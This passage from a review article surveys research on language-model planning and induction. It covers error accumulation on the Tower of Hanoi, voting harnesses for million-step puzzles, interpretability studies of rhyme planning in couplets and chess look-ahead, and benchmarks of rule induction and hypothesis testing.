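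In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They treat this as a further weakness in reasoning, but for the Tower of Hanoi it is further good evidence that the model failed in carrying out the moves.

It is much weaker evidence in the case of Checker Jumping. The algorithm in that prompt is an exhaustive search, which tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error and keep track of every abandoned branch. Its failure could come from either task.

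### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, and that a mistake on one move has no effect on the others. It then completes n moves without error with probability pⁿ. A ten-disk puzzle needs 1,023 moves:

- at 99% accuracy per move, about one run in 29,000 succeeds;
- at 99.9%, about 36% of runs succeed;
- at 99.99%, about 90% succeed.

A model can therefore know exactly what to do, make very few mistakes, and still score close to zero on long puzzles.

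This simple model doesn't fit the Apple results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight disks, it made its first mistake around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, it should have failed nearly half of the five-disk puzzles. It also got past move 100 with ten disks, but sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. If errors depended only on the number of moves already written, Claude would not go wrong sooner on a bigger puzzle.

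Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They start from attention, the mechanism by which the network decides how much weight to give each earlier token. In their account, it gives a little weight to tokens that don't matter, and these small deviations add up as the text grows. The output stays correct until the total crosses a threshold. The same slightly wrong settings apply at every step, so a mistake at one step makes mistakes at others more likely. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

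a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function, a standard integral, and γ is the same integral stopped at its second argument. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent errors, with both set to succeed half the time at 100 moves.

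| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulated deviations (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When deviations accumulate, accuracy stays close to perfect for a while and then falls quickly, which looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. On very long tasks, accuracy falls in proportion to 1/c^q, which is slower than with independent errors.

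Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt explained how to find which disk to move by writing the move number in binary and locating the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, following the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

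The fit is good, but the formula has two adjustable numbers, and a version with uncorrelated deviations fits about as well. The fit is therefore better evidence that errors build up than that attention causes them in this particular way. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fit again once the prompt made the model follow one written method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. A similar change of method could explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

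Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection that long answers fail because the software picks each token partly at random. They turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With randomness on, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but not accumulated error, because a network with slightly wrong attention would make mistakes even if it always chose its most likely token.

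### A million moves, one call at a time

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at every move should remove the limit. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and worked like this:

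1. The harness makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The prompt also states the method. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.
3. The model returns one move and the position that results.
4. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. It also rejects a position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
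5. The harness collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position to the next call.

The voting accounts for most of the reliability. Suppose that the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. It gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each reply is 99.9% accurate, a run of over a million moves has practically no chance of success without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes at each move raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer puzzles would need few extra votes.

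Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake, and discarding suspect replies reduces that risk. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. Long or badly formatted replies often came from the same few steps. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model mistook disk 14, which was at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk.

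The model did not have to plan. On every other move it only had to shift the smallest disk in a fixed direction, and on the rest it had to find the only legal move with another disk. It also had to copy the new position correctly. Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy and were testing execution, but add that it is the strategy models most often suggest when asked. They don't say whether the calls ran in order. The correct positions in this puzzle can be worked out in advance, so the harness could have run many calls at once.

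Splitting a long puzzle into short calls is not enough if the model has no rule for choosing moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches, but they based their prompts on Apple's originals, which leave the method to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about eight disks. In Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-puzzle study, models that chose one move per call, also without a rule, solved no puzzles.

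### When voting makes things worse

The million-step system depends on the right answer being the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails in Checker Jumping. Unlike Apple's team, they gave the models a strategy that leads directly to a solution. Making a separate call for each move was generally more reliable than writing the whole solution at once.

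In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking more votes makes errors on those few moves more likely. For example, if the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the other 60%, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes about 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten votes less than 2% of the time.

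After a wrong vote, the next call receives only the wrong board, without any earlier board, so the model cannot detect and repair the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

On the hardest moves examined, the models usually miscounted. o4-mini tended to leave one checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue. Starting a call directly at the hard move was part of the cause. In a puzzle with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when the call began at that move, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier and the model wrote out the moves leading up to it, and every time when it began two moves earlier.

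LEAD uses this effect. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it prompts for sequences of eight moves, starting from the current board and from the one before it. It throws away any sequence that contradicts a move already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. With 11 checkers a side, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with separate calls and voting, and 100% with LEAD. With 12 a side, the figures were 16% and 56%. LEAD did better on the larger puzzle with 13 a side, solving 76%, which suggests that a few awkward boards matter more than length. At that size, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

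LEAD never takes back an accepted move, so it works by preventing mistakes. A simpler check might have prevented many of them. Meyerson's harness rejected any position with a missing or extra disk, and the same test would catch a board with the wrong number of checkers. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect replies would help against systematic errors, but they did not try this check.

### Choosing moves and carrying them out

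Models fail at the Tower of Hanoi mostly in carrying out the moves. They could write a program that solves the puzzle, and giving them the method in the prompt did not delay the collapse in accuracy. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors came mainly from picking the wrong move and less often from updating the position incorrectly. But the prompt contained the rule for picking the right move, so these were mistakes in applying a known method. The puzzle offers almost no choice once the method is known, so it is a poor test of planning.

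Accumulated error can hardly explain failure on a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would finish it about 90% of the time. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested usually went wrong by move four. They were choosing bad moves or misapplying the rule about who may be left with whom. Gemini 2.5 Pro's difficulty with five pairs and a boat that holds three also looks like a failure to choose good moves, since it managed nearly 200 moves when the choices were easy.

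Both problems appear in Checker Jumping. The models Apple tested had no usable strategy and failed on puzzles needing 24 moves, whereas o4-mini, with a strategy, separate calls and voting, usually solved puzzles needing 143. The comparison is rough because both the models and the set-up changed, but the earlier models probably failed at choosing moves. In the larger puzzles, where the prompt included the strategy, the main error was updating the board incorrectly.

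For Blocksworld, nobody in this dispute tested models with the algorithm in the prompt, which would separate failure to plan from accumulated error. The sizes at which models failed on all these puzzles also come mostly from tests of 2025 systems. On the boards that Cheng and Ling used in 2026, the strongest models wrote sliding-puzzle solutions of more than 100 moves without an illegal move, so at least some of the trouble with carrying out moves has since gone away.

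## Signs of planning inside the network

Search and a fixed procedure can produce the same valid plan, so to find out which one a model used, researchers have to examine the network's activations while it writes. So far they have mostly done this with models writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a much smaller problem than Blocksworld.

### Probing, patching and steering

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers that each produce 5,376 numbers per token. Researchers use three techniques to find out what these numbers do.

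A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations at one position. The simplest kind computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are weights fitted during training, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If a probe can predict the last word of the second line from activations at the end of the first, those activations contain information about that word. The network may still make no use of it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning.

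Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copy the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model continue. If the second line now ends in "appear", the copied activations influenced the rhyme.

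Steering adds numbers to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, calculate the numbers to add like this:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in -ight − average activations for lines ending in -ing)

They add this vector at a single token after a line ending in -ing, and count how often the next line ends in -ight.

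Patching and steering are causal interventions, so they give stronger evidence than a probe. They can still mislead, because an inserted signal might have an effect that the network's own signal doesn't.

### The rabbit couplet

A model could write the second line in two ways. It could improvise, writing sensible words until the line is nearly over and then looking for one that rhymes. Or it could settle on an ending first and write towards it. Maar and colleagues divide the second method into two parts. Forward planning means creating an internal representation of a later word before reaching it. Backward planning means using that representation to choose the words in between. (These terms have nothing to do with the forward and regression planners of classical planning.)

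Researchers therefore replace the representation of the rhyme at the end of line one, then check whether the last word of line two changes and whether the words before it change in a way that leads to the new ending. The second check is needed because, as Hanna and Ameisen explain, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but it would write "is" next whichever city it represented.

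*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. To check, they trained a second network that approximates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

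When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that led to "rabbit". Injecting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could make the line end in "green". These interventions worked only at the line-break token.

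In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure counts only the last word, and the printed examples differ in how well the rest of the line leads up to it. After a line about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produced stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", which clearly builds up to the ending. Injecting "green" after a line about a bot named Claude produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line suggests a colour.

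Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the couplet as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often the model uses it. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because the company hasn't released the model's weights.

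### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues repeated the test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered between ten groups of rhyming words and generated 1,000 couplets per condition. Adding the steering vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

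This looks like the Haiku result, but the intervention is on the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. A model that made no plan, and simply retrieved this word when producing the rhyme, would respond to the intervention in the same way. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme is represented there, the network must have put it there.

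At the line break, steering had a strong effect in only two model sizes, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came to a very similar result with different methods. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word after it. Ma and Rui then patched the activations in all layers at once, at either the rhyme word or the line break:

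| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B encoded information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it. A study that relied on probes would have concluded that all three model families had a plan at that position. Size alone doesn't explain the difference from Gemma-3-27B, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large.

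In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The network had apparently copied the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads, which move information between tokens. Patching only the route through these five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, while patching everything at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Steering experiments with far more data showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family, which makes the small sample less worrying.

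Gemma3 27B also does not rely on the line break alone to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break, the model still rhymed well. It rhymed poorly only when they blocked both.

These models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. The chance of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhymes. The evidence that a model plans for a particular word like "rabbit" therefore still comes mainly from Haiku.

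### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, and their prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, so their results can't show backward planning. The other two studies of open models tested for it and got conflicting results. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in all 23 models, including several from the Qwen3 family. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found almost no backward planning in couplets.

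Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and gave the model the rest of that line on its own. If the model had written the line to lead up to a rhyme, it should often restore that rhyme even without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the same rate. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

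Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that even the largest rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes helped, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, kept the steering on, and had the model complete each one. The model produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the changed words had not made the new rhyme more likely.

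Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the studies measure planning. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so even a faint trace of the rhyme in the second can raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen leave a strong rhyme signal in place, so the words have to add something to it. A line with slight preparation for its rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second.

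The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so they may have replaced only part of the representation. The vector used by Maar and colleagues, by contrast, may carry more than the rhyme. Words that end in -ight include "light", "night" and "bright", so steering towards their average could change a line's topic as well as its sound, which might partly explain a line about golden light. Even without steering, a first line about the night makes a second line about light more likely, whether or not the model plans the rhyme.

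Both studies suggest that any preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information, and these usually affect the next word only towards the end of the line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active just before the line ends and direct attention back to the first line's rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, they also found a feature for a specific word shortly before a phrase such as "in the night". The two sets of results are compatible if these models sometimes prepare the last few words of a line but rarely the whole line. Running both measures on the same couplets would be a good test of this.

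### Planning one word ahead

Grammar provides clearer evidence of planning, over an even shorter distance. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals Hanna and Ameisen examined, only the one with 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and the smallest two always chose "a".

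Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in models that had chosen the wrong article. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and which a model can choose by default. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features might simply resemble the output for "an". They froze the network's other features so that the planning features could act only directly on the output, and most of the effect disappeared.

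Sums are better evidence of planning than "an accountant", which could effectively be one long word to the model and so involve no planning. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. When they steered the model at the question mark, it wrote "is" instead of "are" in 93% of samples and gave the answer as 1 in 58%. When they put "is" in the prompt instead, it never answered 1, so the verb can't have caused the wrong answer. In this case the model seems to have chosen its verb to fit an answer it had not yet written, though steering was less effective on most of the other questions.

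### Look-ahead in a chess network

The couplet experiments had a precedent in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero. It is a transformer, like a language model, but it takes a chess position as input, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and outputs a probability for every legal move. In normal play, a search program calls the network many times per move. Jenner and colleagues left this program out and studied a single forward pass.

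The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers replaced Leela's activations with those from a nearly identical position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 here) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two positions, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. This comparison shows that the probe's accuracy came mostly from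 what Leela had learned, rather than from the probe's own computation.

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several lines, as search would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though this depends heavily on the position.

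Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output favoured another. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions, but the later layers favoured safer moves. Steering against that bias recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism produced a particular answer.

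Chess is also an unusually good setting for finding look-ahead. Leela was trained to match how highly a search program rated each move, so looking ahead directly improved its training score. A language model is first trained to predict existing text, which supplies the correct next word even after a bad prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may strengthen it, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. Their experiments did not test this idea.

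### From one line of verse to hundreds of steps

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break, while some of the competition tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 attempted need plans of more than 1,000 actions. Many sentences can end in "light", so a model that has chosen that ending has little left to work out, but in Blocksworld one move in the wrong order can make the rest of the plan fail. The couplet experiments show networks representing a goal early and, at best, choosing a few words to suit it, but not working out a series of steps that depend on one another.

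Lindsey and colleagues found that "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, which is their closest evidence of search. They did not show that the network compares the two candidates and rejects one. In separate work, researchers have recovered search algorithms from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

A model may not need a long internal plan to produce a long written one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so each forward pass may have to look only a short way ahead. The weak backward planning in Qwen-3 is therefore poor evidence against the long plans that other models have written with a scratchpad. The rhyming results also don't answer an argument from Kambhampati and colleagues, quoted by Maar and colleagues, that a system taking constant time per token can't do principled reasoning on its own, because finding a rhyme takes very little computation.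 The experiments do rule out the cruder claim that a model trained to predict the next token never represents anything beyond it.

In a more relevant experiment, researchers could give a model a planning task, replace its internal representation of the goal or of a late step, and see whether its early actions changed to fit. Hanna and Ameisen kept to simple tasks because the Qwen-3 models they could analyse struggle with complex ones, and most of the models that solve large planning tasks are closed. DeepSeek-R1 is a candidate, since its weights are public and it solved many of the competition tasks. Patching it would require no extra training, but it is nearly ten times larger than the largest network that Ma and Rui patched.

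## Tests of induction from examples

A correct prediction for a new case doesn't show that a model has inferred the rule, so some researchers also ask the model to state the rule in words. Models can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

### Predicting the next case and stating the rule

Psychologists have long studied rule learning with invented words. A participant sees a few objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, decides which are "wudsy", and then learns the right answers. After many sets, most people have a good idea of what the word means. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave this test to language models, describing the objects in words ("medium blue rectangle"). They used 112 rules, with about 75 objects per rule, and compared the models with earlier results from about 22 people per rule. "And",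 "or" and "not" are enough to express 34 of the rules. The other 78 also refer to the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

On the simpler rules, GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects, and people averaged 93.2%. On the harder rules, GPT-4 reached 73.7% and people 79.2%. A press report on this work, The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*, gives 90.8% for GPT-4 on the simpler rules, which is its average over all the objects.

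Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set. By the end, its rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of the harder ones. A Bayesian program with logical operations built in managed 82.4% and 22.7%. These are some of GPT-4's final rules:

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Known labels it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| not a circle | triangle or rectangle | 100% |
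| blue or green | green, or a blue triangle or rectangle | 95% |
| circle or blue, but not both | a large green circle or a medium yellow circle | 71% |
| same colour as another object in the set | large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% |

The rule in the top row is correct, though worded differently. The rule below it leaves out blue circles but still gets 95% of the labels right. A model can therefore predict well without having the correct rule, because a mistake about one kind of object lowers its accuracy only slightly.

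GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule for 96.3% of objects, and Loo and colleagues infer that both came from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels, so it may have been following its own text. Its accuracy on the simpler rules fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state a rule, which suggests that it had been using something better than the rule it could put into words. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop may be partly chance.

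*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop on biology and chemistry tasks. In one task, the model must work out how groups of three DNA letters translate into amino acids. The real table is in biology textbooks, so Lin and colleagues also used shuffled tables that no model could have memorised. Across the benchmark, models generally did worse when they had to state a hypothesis and apply it than when they answered directly.

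A model can also have the right rule and fail to carry it out. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text games in which a model had to infer hidden rules from demonstrations and then act on them over several steps. Carrying out the steps caused additional failures, much as in the Tower of Hanoi. Changing the surface wording made little difference. The models showed some ability to induce rules, but it varied a lot across the eight tasks. Methods for steering models towards induction helped with rules about the attributes of things, but not reliably with rules about procedures.

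### Hypothesis search

Parab and colleagues tested hypothesis search on lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues developed the method in 2023 for grid puzzles. The model proposes 64 rules in English, condenses them to eight, and turns these into Python programs. The harness tests the programs on the examples, sends failed ones back for repair, and runs the best one on the new list.

Parab and colleagues used 100 list functions that other researchers had already tested on people. For each function, the system made 11 predictions, the first without any examples and the last after ten. It learned functions at about the same rate as people. GPT-4o and Codex, which wrote a program directly from the examples, solved fewer functions and improved less as they saw more examples.

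They then checked whether the right rule was present at each stage. Another language model compared the English rules with a correct description of each function. The shares in the next table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported rates.

| Right rule among the 64? | Right rule among the eight? | Share of trials | New list solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 95.9% |
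| Yes | No | 12% | 75.3% |
| No | No | 54% | 37.0% |

Over all trials, the system solved 62.0% of the new lists. It solved about 91% when the model had proposed the right rule at the start, and 37% when it hadn't. Parab and colleagues conclude that proposing rules is the main weakness. Condensing the list of proposed rules also discarded about a quarter of the correct ones before they were tested. Testing all 64 would avoid this but take many more calls to the model.

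These averages probably understate how well the model proposes rules, because they include trials with no examples or only one, where even a perfect reasoner would usually have to guess. Similar learning curves also don't show that people and the system learn the rules in the same way. The people, unlike the system, had no interpreter to test their ideas.

The method may work largely because of the interpreter. Lin and colleagues tried a smaller version, with five hypotheses at a time and up to three rounds of revision. When a rule was hard to write as a program, the model applied each hypothesis itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model they tested, fell from an average of 43.8% on the benchmark to 39.1% with this method. GPT-4.1 gained less than a percentage point and Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly changed. Some of these tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, require knowledge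 of chemistry as well as induction, so the results are only loosely comparable with those on number lists.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built a benchmark called INABHYD to measure whether a model prefers simple rules to complicated ones that fit equally well, which a test on one new case can't show. Each question describes an invented hierarchy of concepts with made-up names such as "wumpus", and leaves out one or more facts. The model is given observations that follow from the missing facts and has to propose hypotheses that explain them. For example, with ordinary words in place of the made-up ones, if Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute, the expected hypothesis is that all cats are cute.

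An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the missing facts exactly. Sun and Saparov also score its quality:

q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per missing fact)

A "use" is one appearance in the proofs of the observations, and an answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In the paper's example, the missing facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy, and that all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each of these three times. Suppose that a model gets the first two right, but replaces the third with two narrower claims, that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2. Dividing by the average of 3 for the missing facts gives a quality of 2/3, or 0.67.

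Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3. With one missing fact and a hierarchy one level deep, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the hierarchies became deeper and dropped significantly when several facts were missing from a complex one. In those cases, the models often gave explanations that covered all the observations but were not the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning for reasoning helped moderately.

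The quality score rewards reuse but doesn't penalize a rule for being too broad. For example, "all animals are hairy" could explain the same observations as "all mammals are hairy" and be used just as often. Strong accuracy detects that mistake, so the two scores are more informative together.

### Hidden rules in games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models do worse at induction than non-reasoning models, even though they can write out several rules and check each against the examples. They gave eight models short records of play from altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game, and asked for the rules. In the chess version, four kinds of piece move in fairly ordinary ways, and another four follow special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one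 square diagonally. They built 225 chess records from different combinations of rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each rule a model stated matched the true one.

Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the special chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how errors change from one reasoning step to the next. If eₖ is the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step k, then

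eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here γ is how far the step moves the belief, α is how well the step addresses the real problem, and ε is random error. A well-aimed step (α near 1) shrinks the old error but adds a little noise. If α is negative, the step makes the error larger. Jin and colleagues argue that the average error is therefore U-shaped, with an ideal number of steps after which more reasoning does harm. But the U shape requires an assumption beyond the equation, for instance that later steps are less well aimed. If γ and α are the same at every step, the average squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level without turning back up.

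A simpler explanation is that most of the reasoning models were smaller. Jin and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the full DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger. Of the other reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Grok-3-Mini and o3, only o3 was a flagship model. It is also unclear how much evidence the models had. According to the description, a typical record has 10 to 12 moves and each of the eight pieces appears at least three times, but that would take at least 24 moves. With so few moves per piece, another rule might fit as well as the intended one, and the judge would mark it wrong.

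### The 2-4-6 task

In these game records, the model can't ask for more evidence. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason designed in 1960, the participant chooses the evidence. The rule was "any increasing numbers", but Wason told people only that 2, 4, 6 fit it. They could propose other triples and learn whether those fit too. Many people guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test triples such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. These fit the real rule as well, so people become more confident in their wrong guess.

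Because the guess is narrower than the rule, every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so confirming tests can't reveal the mistake. The participant has to propose a triple that the guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3, and learn that it fits the rule anyway. Testing triples that fit the guess can work better when the guess is too broad. If the guess is "any three numbers", for example, 6, 4, 2 can expose the mistake because it fits the guess but not the rule.

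*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in Wason's version with words, since that version is probably in the models' training data. If the rule is "they are animals", a game might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, so the player's first guess is likely to be too narrow. On each turn, the player either states its current hypothesis and proposes three new items, or makes a final guess. A second copy of the same model answers, and the game ends after 20 turns. Each of 12 models played 100 games.

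| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat (reasoning) | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 68% |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best without reasoning) | 41% |
| Other models without reasoning | 33–35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano (reasoning) | 12% |

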